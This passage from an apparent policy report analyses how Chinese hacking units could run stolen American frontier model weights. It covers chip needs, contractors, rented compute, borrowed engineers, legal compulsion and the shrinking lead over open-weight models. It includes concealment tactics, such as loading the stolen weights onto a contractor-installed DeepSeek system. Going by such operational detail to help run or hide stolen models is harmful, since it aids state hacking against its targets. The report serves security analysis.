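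Moonshot fits better, but the evidence is limited. Alibaba is a major investor in Moonshot and reportedly made part of its investment as credit for its cloud. Cunningham thinks both Moonshot and DeepSeek still save Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, but that does not show who owns them. A successful developer might also rent only temporarily. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

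If Moonshot ran a stolen model on rented machines, at least two companies would have to know something about the project, which would make it harder to keep secret. A developer such as Moonshot might be more useful for its staff, who could work on a state-owned cluster.

### Military ties and the companies' denials

The US Department of Defense's list of "Chinese military companies" includes firms it believes contribute to military-civil fusion as well as those that work directly for the PLA. Huawei and the parent groups of the three telecom operators have been on the list since 2021. The department added Tencent in January 2025. Tencent called this "clearly a mistake" and said it was neither a military company nor a supplier. Later that year, Bloomberg reported that the department had concluded that Alibaba and Baidu also belonged on the list. Alibaba denied being a military company or taking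 any part in military-civil fusion.

Being on the list is weak evidence that a company would run a secret model, because the legal definition is broad and the department publishes little of its reasoning. The more specific reports vary in quality.

The evidence about Huawei is the most relevant. In 2019, Bloomberg found at least ten research projects on which Huawei employees had worked with people from PLA bodies, including one with NUDT on analyzing satellite images. Huawei said it was not aware of employees publishing such research as individuals. It also said it had no research partnerships with PLA-affiliated institutions and did not customize products for the military. The papers show contact between engineers, but not that Huawei's management approved it. Huawei's long cooperation with Peng Cheng Lab, whose cyber range the PLA is believed to use, is much better documented, although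 the lab is formally civilian.

The most serious accusation is that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States. It comes from a White House memo that the Financial Times described in November 2025. The newspaper could not verify the accusation, the public has not seen the intelligence behind it, and Alibaba dismissed it as nonsense. If the accusation is true, Alibaba has already done work at least as sensitive as running a stolen model.

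The evidence that Baidu helps the PLA is weaker. In January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a PLA university had tested a military AI system with Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu said it had no connection with the university and that the researchers must have used the public version. Baidu's account is plausible, since PLA researchers also use American models without help from the companies that made them.

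American officials have also accused model developers of helping China's military. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped the country's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The US government blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025 for supporting military modernization, and Zhipu said the blacklisting had no factual basis. Most public accusations against ByteDance concern Chinese access to TikTok users' data rather than work for the PLA. ByteDance denies giving that data to the Chinese government.

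None of these reports describes a company running a large language model on a classified network for the PLA or the MSS. Such experience would matter most, but companies would also be least likely to advertise it.

### What a company would have to give up

Spare capacity is a smaller problem for these companies than China's chip shortage suggests. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that demand at home is so strong that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. But a company with 100,000 accelerators could free 2,500 by postponing some of its own experiments, which it would not have to explain to customers. The 500 analysts would need so few chips that only the people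 managing the cluster might notice.

Secrecy is harder to arrange. Chinese law forbids connecting computers that hold state secrets to the internet, but commercial clouds serve customers over it. A company would have to seal off part of a data center, as the operator of a shared supercomputer would. At some sites it would also need the cooperation of another company, such as VNET, a New York-listed data-center business that operates the campus at Bayin Ulanqab. The telecom operators' clouds mainly serve government bodies and state-owned companies, according to MERICS, so their staff are used to official customers. But most government work is not secret, and a cloud that handles tax records may not be suitable for stolen weights.

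American agencies have an easier choice because Amazon opened a separate cloud for top-secret work in 2014, and American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counts in all of China.

The Chinese companies that are best at building models also have the most to lose abroad. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services in many countries. ByteDance depends on foreign users, advertisers and computing. It uses a cluster in Malaysia through the American company Oracle, and that cluster is the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of computing abroad. If the United States caught ByteDance running stolen American weights, it could cut off access to the cluster, and the lost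 computing power might be worth more to the company than the stolen model.

Huawei has much less to fear, because American sanctions have restricted its business since 2019. The three telecom operators lost their New York listings in 2021. An intelligence service that wanted a willing partner would therefore probably approach Huawei or a telecom operator before Alibaba or ByteDance. But if the stolen software ran only on Nvidia chips, using Alibaba's H20s could save months of work.

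## Whether a shortfall forces a unit to hand the model over

Instead of giving a stolen model to Huawei or Alibaba, which have the chips to run it, a hacking unit could buy more machines, hire a contractor to install the model on its premises, rent computing time, or borrow engineers. These arrangements solve different problems. For example, renting computing time doesn't help a unit that has enough chips but no kernel engineers.

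| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who does the work | What the unit keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying machines | The unit | Its own staff | The weights, the secret and all decisions about use | Money, and time while it waits for delivery |
| Contractor on site | The unit | The contractor at first, then the unit | The weights and all decisions about use | Some secrecy, and independence when something breaks |
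| Renting computing | A company or computing center | The unit's staff | Decisions about use | Physical control of the weights |
| Borrowing engineers | The unit | People from a company, university or laboratory | The weights and all decisions about use | Some secrecy, and the expertise when they leave |
| Full handoff | The new operator | The new operator | A copy of the weights | Daily control of the model |

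A unit that hands over the file, as in the last row, can keep a copy, so the step is less drastic than it sounds. The unit could go on examining the model on its own two nodes while a company runs thousands of agents elsewhere. But the company can also copy the file, and the unit has no reliable way to take the file back.

### Buying machines or hiring an installer

Buying machines gives the unit the most control, but if the supplier only delivers them, the unit has to do all the engineering itself. The 396-million-yuan cluster in WireScreen's records consists of 474 nodes that NUDT ordered from Digital China, a listed distributor of computer equipment. That is about 835,000 yuan per node, less than the price of two H200s in October 2026. Most of the nodes therefore probably have few or no modern accelerators, and the cluster may be much less useful for running a stolen model than its total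 price suggests.

A contractor can supply both machines and people. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. The sample was small, since the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, but it shows that units are used to having outsiders build their language-model systems.

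One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company that is eligible for classified projects and builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators. According to Cheung and Lau, a significant share of its revenue appears to come from AI hardware contracts with the PLA and other defense bodies, worth tens of millions of yuan. The 48 H200s that could serve 500 analysts would cost about 21 million yuan, so 100 Trust already works at roughly that scale.

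However, 100 Trust's experience is with DeepSeek's models, for which the Ascend software already exists. The company has fewer than 300 employees, and it is unclear whether they include the kernel engineers that an unfamiliar American model would need. Although the company was eligible for secret work, a February 2026 notice on the PLA's procurement platform showed that it had received a one-year ban for submitting falsified bidding materials.

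A unit might not need to tell its contractor about the theft. It could order an ordinary DeepSeek system, wait for the installers to leave, and load the stolen weights itself. This would work best if the stolen model's design were similar to one the serving software already supported. The unit would still need a few capable engineers, and would have to put DeepSeek's model back before calling the contractor for repairs.

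The PLA has many other contractors to choose from. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analyzed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They looked most closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two:

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that do not report state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
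| State-owned companies | Not given here | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies won fewer contracts than the first group but received far more money. At the October 2026 price, their average contract would buy eleven H200s, enough to load a model the size of V4-Pro, while the first group's would buy only two. A private firm that could equip a unit for daily service would therefore be unusual, though the figures leave out classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues note that winning public bids can give a company access to invitation-only contracts, which a unit would probably use for a stolen model.

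A small contractor may also have ties to a large AI company. iFlytek Digital won 20 of the contracts, more than any other company that did not report state ownership. One was for a speech-processing and translation system. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were still among its ultimate owners after the sale. A unit that hired such a firm could get help from the larger company's engineers without dealing with that company directly.

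### Renting computing

CSET describes one of the few PLA requests for rented computing. In July 2024, a unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Core hours usually measure the use of ordinary processors, and 10 million would keep about 1,140 cores busy for a year, roughly the number in 18 servers with 64 cores each. The unit may therefore mainly have wanted to run simulations. The V100 is also poorly suited to a frontier model because it has at most 32 GB of memory, and V4-Pro's weights alone would fill more than 25 V100s.

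A second contract is closer to what a thief would need. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles the PLA's supplies and transport, awarded a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) agreement for hours on AI chips to Paratera, a company that sells time on other organizations' computers. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, the full sum would buy 1.4 million hours, enough to run 160 GPUs for a year or to repeat the computation behind DeepSeek-R1's adaptation more than nine times. The sum may be a maximum that the force never reaches, and better chips may cost more.

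Costello found that military buyers increasingly relied on services like this. One attraction is that the banned chips stay in a commercial data center and the military only sends in jobs, so American officials have no delivery to intercept.

Renting suits short projects that need many chips. A unit with 48 H20s could run the model for its analysts on those chips and rent a few hundred more for a month of full fine-tuning. But it would have to put the weights on the provider's disks, where administrators could copy them. Nvidia's H100 has a mode meant to stop data-center staff from reading what the chip processes, but the A100 and V100 do not. The provider might not notice anything unusual, because many customers run large models, but the unit would have to trust it not to look.

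A unit that rented machines would still need its own engineers to make the model work. If they couldn't do it on the unit's machines, they probably couldn't do it on rented ones either, unless the rented chips were Nvidia's and the unit's were Huawei's.

### Borrowing engineers

A unit that has the chips may need outside engineers for only a few months. Once the model runs reliably, the 9 to 17 people needed for daily service can include more ordinary operators and fewer specialists. A company that lends its engineers can also keep paying their salaries, so military pay scales don't apply to them.

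No public source describes a Chinese company lending engineers to run a model for a hacking unit, but universities have done similar work. CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion* summarizes a study of six Chinese universities with ties to state-sponsored hacking teams. The universities' roles ranged from recruitment to running cyber operations. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a leading civilian university, signed 14 public defense contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. One involved tracking fast-moving targets with layered AI models.

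These cases show that civilian researchers will work for the armed forces and even for hackers. They are weaker evidence about kernel engineers, who are more likely to work at Huawei or DeepSeek. Borrowing two of them would attract little notice, but a model with an unfamiliar design might need 10 to 25 engineers, all of whom would need clearance before starting.

Those engineers would also take what they learned back to their employers. Someone who spent three months moving a stolen model to new chips would know its design very well. The unit might consider this a leak, while China's leaders might be glad that one of their AI companies had gained the knowledge.

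### What the law can compel

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law gives the state a legal basis for demanding this help. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies ask for that support. The law covers the intelligence arms of the state security system, the police and the military, so the MSS and at least part of the Cyberspace Force could probably use it.

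Article 17 lets intelligence officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment where necessary. They must return what they take and pay for its use. The article doesn't mention accelerators, but an agency could read "communications equipment" broadly or take over a building that contains them. Someone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days of detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

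The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 gives the government wider powers to requisition civilian equipment, but only once it has ordered a mobilization. An agency could hardly use it to get a few thousand chips for a secret project in peacetime.

The wording of these laws probably protects companies very little. Intelligence work must respect lawful rights, but the Communist Party leads China's courts, and a company that sued the MSS would be taking a great risk. The more important limits are practical. Chinese officials can order engineers to work on the stolen model, but can't make them work hard. Since small errors in serving software are difficult to find, the unit might not know whether an engineer was unwilling or just stuck. Officials also have much less power over staff and machines abroad.

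The state may often not need to compel companies to help. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organizations that bid for AI-related PLA contracts in two years, more than twice the number that won one. DeepSeek also helped willingly, if the American accusation against it is true, although ordinary support is not the same as running stolen weights. The law matters most for a company like Alibaba, which has the right chips but could lose a great deal abroad.

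### How American agencies divide the work

American agencies have used several of these arrangements to run frontier models on secret networks, although with the developers' permission.

At Los Alamos, a company installed its model on a government-owned machine. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model. They installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says that Venado has since moved to a classified network and that researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* says the company planned the installation with Microsoft.

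Los Alamos has run supercomputers for decades, but it still brought in OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI had its own reasons to keep a close watch on its weights, so its involvement doesn't prove that the laboratory's staff couldn't have done the job. The arrangement does show that a state laboratory can run a company's frontier model without sending secret data to the company's cloud.

The laboratory also had to decide who could use the machine. Gary Grider, who directs its high-performance computing, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start. Moving Venado to the secure network then cut off some scientific projects, which was one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for 2026. Peng Cheng Lab would face the same problem if it sealed off part of Cloud Brain III for a stolen model.

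Intelligence agencies can also rent computing capacity. AWS's *Top Secret Cloud* describes machines that Amazon owns and runs, which are physically isolated from other networks and supported around the clock by American citizens with security clearances. Amazon has announced that it will invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for government customers at various levels of secrecy. Those customers will be able to use Anthropic's Claude and leading open-weight models on it.

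OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes an arrangement that combines rented model access with borrowed staff. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War by the administration, can use OpenAI's models on classified systems only through the cloud. OpenAI keeps control of its safety measures and provides cleared engineers to help the government. A thief could copy most of this arrangement, but it would have no developer to call about problems with the model, and nobody would restrict the thief's use of it.

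The main American advantage is an existing cleared cloud. If an American agency stole an unreleased Chinese model, it could rent isolated machines from a company that has handled secret data for years. No public source describes a Chinese cloud of comparable size for top-secret work. The MSS might have to build one, or seal off part of a commercial data center, before it could rent on the same terms.

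### Full handoff in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a full handoff is fictional. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model. China's top AI company, the fictional DeepCent, then runs the model to speed up its own research.

In the scenario, the handoff is easy because the government prepared for it before the theft. It had brought the country's best AI researchers together under DeepCent and started sending most new chips to a secure site beside a nuclear power plant, so the hacking unit doesn't have to find a contractor or persuade a reluctant company.

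DeepCent makes sense as the operator in AI 2027 because the stolen model is used to speed up AI research. That takes thousands of chips and many researchers, which no hacking unit is known to have. A unit that wanted to break into one well-defended network would have much less reason to involve DeepCent. The scenario also depends on a decision by China's top leaders to pool the country's AI chips. In reality, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek still have separate fleets and compete with one another, and a provincial MSS office could not merge them.

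A company might also want the model when the unit has no shortage. The company's researchers could study the design or train their own model on the stolen one's answers, and those gains would last after the stolen model was out of date. The government might therefore order a handoff to benefit Chinese industry.

### What open-weight models do to the value of a handoff

A unit can download a fairly good substitute for free, so the stolen model is only worth the trouble while it remains clearly better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from as much as ten through most of 2025. The gap in general ability was smaller, averaging four months between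 January and May 2026 according to Epoch AI.

This gives a rough estimate of how long a stolen model stays ahead:

months of advantage ≈ months stolen before release + open-weight gap − months needed to get it working

Suppose a unit steals a model on the day of its release and the gap in cyber skills is six and a half months. With the developer's code and Nvidia chips, engineers might have the model working within a month, which leaves more than five months of advantage. If moving it to Ascend chips takes four months, two and a half months are left. Spending another three months choosing a company, clearing its staff and sealing off machines would more than use up that time. If the theft happens three months before release, the unit has three more months of advantage in each case.

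The advantage shrinks gradually and varies by task, but the formula treats it as ending on a particular day. For translation and report writing, the advantage may be small from the start. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information and write documents, according to CSET. Cheung and Lau found that Chinese police used DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Units like these would have little reason to share a dangerous secret to get a slightly better model.

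Hacking is different because a small improvement in skill can decide whether an attack works. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Yet free models can already do damage. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped.

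A hacking unit would therefore probably use an open-weight model for routine work and save the stolen one for targets where the open-weight model failed. It would then need fewer chips to run the stolen model and be less likely to hand it over. A short lead over open-weight models also favors operators with machines and engineers ready to start. If the unit needs a partner, it has little reason to choose one that must first build a cluster.

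### Matching uses to operators

The estimates below are for a model the size of V4-Pro. They assume that the thief has the developer's code or that the model has a familiar design.

| Use | Rough needs | Bodies that could support it | Most plausible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the model | 1–2 nodes and 3–7 people | A Cyberspace Force unit or MSS office with modern nodes; the Jiangnan Institute | Its own machines, or a small purchase |
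| Daily service for 500 people, or 100 agents attacking one problem | 48 H20s and 9–17 people | Jiangnan or NUDT; a central MSS data center, if there is one | Buying machines, with a contractor or a few borrowed engineers |
| Retraining all the weights | At least 225 H20s and several dozen people | Peng Cheng Lab; a university team on Huawei's machines; possibly NUDT | Rented or reserved machines with borrowed engineers |
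| Running 10,000 agents | About 3,200 H20s or 2,500 Ascend chips, and several dozen people | Peng Cheng Lab with Huawei's help; Huawei, Alibaba or another large cloud company | A reserved part of a cluster, or a full handoff |

A shortage of chips or engineers shouldn't force a unit to hand the model over for either of the first two uses. The most likely exception is a unit that has only Ascend chips and a model with an unfamiliar design. It might decide that giving the model to Huawei for a few months would be quicker than borrowing 20 Huawei engineers, and then take back the working version.

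Retraining would probably require moving the weights off the unit's premises, but the unit could still choose the training tasks and keep the result. Running 10,000 agents is the hardest job for the unit to control, because the operator supplies nearly all the machines and people. Even then, the unit could keep its target list secret and have the agents look for flaws in widely used software, which would reveal little about whom it planned to attack. Secrecy and rivalry between agencies could lead the unit to accept a smaller operation rather than share the model.

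Just loading a model with 10 trillion parameters would take nearly 60 H200s, which would cost about 26 million yuan. A unit that could examine V4-Pro by itself might need NUDT's or Peng Cheng Lab's machines even to check whether its stolen copy of this larger model was complete.
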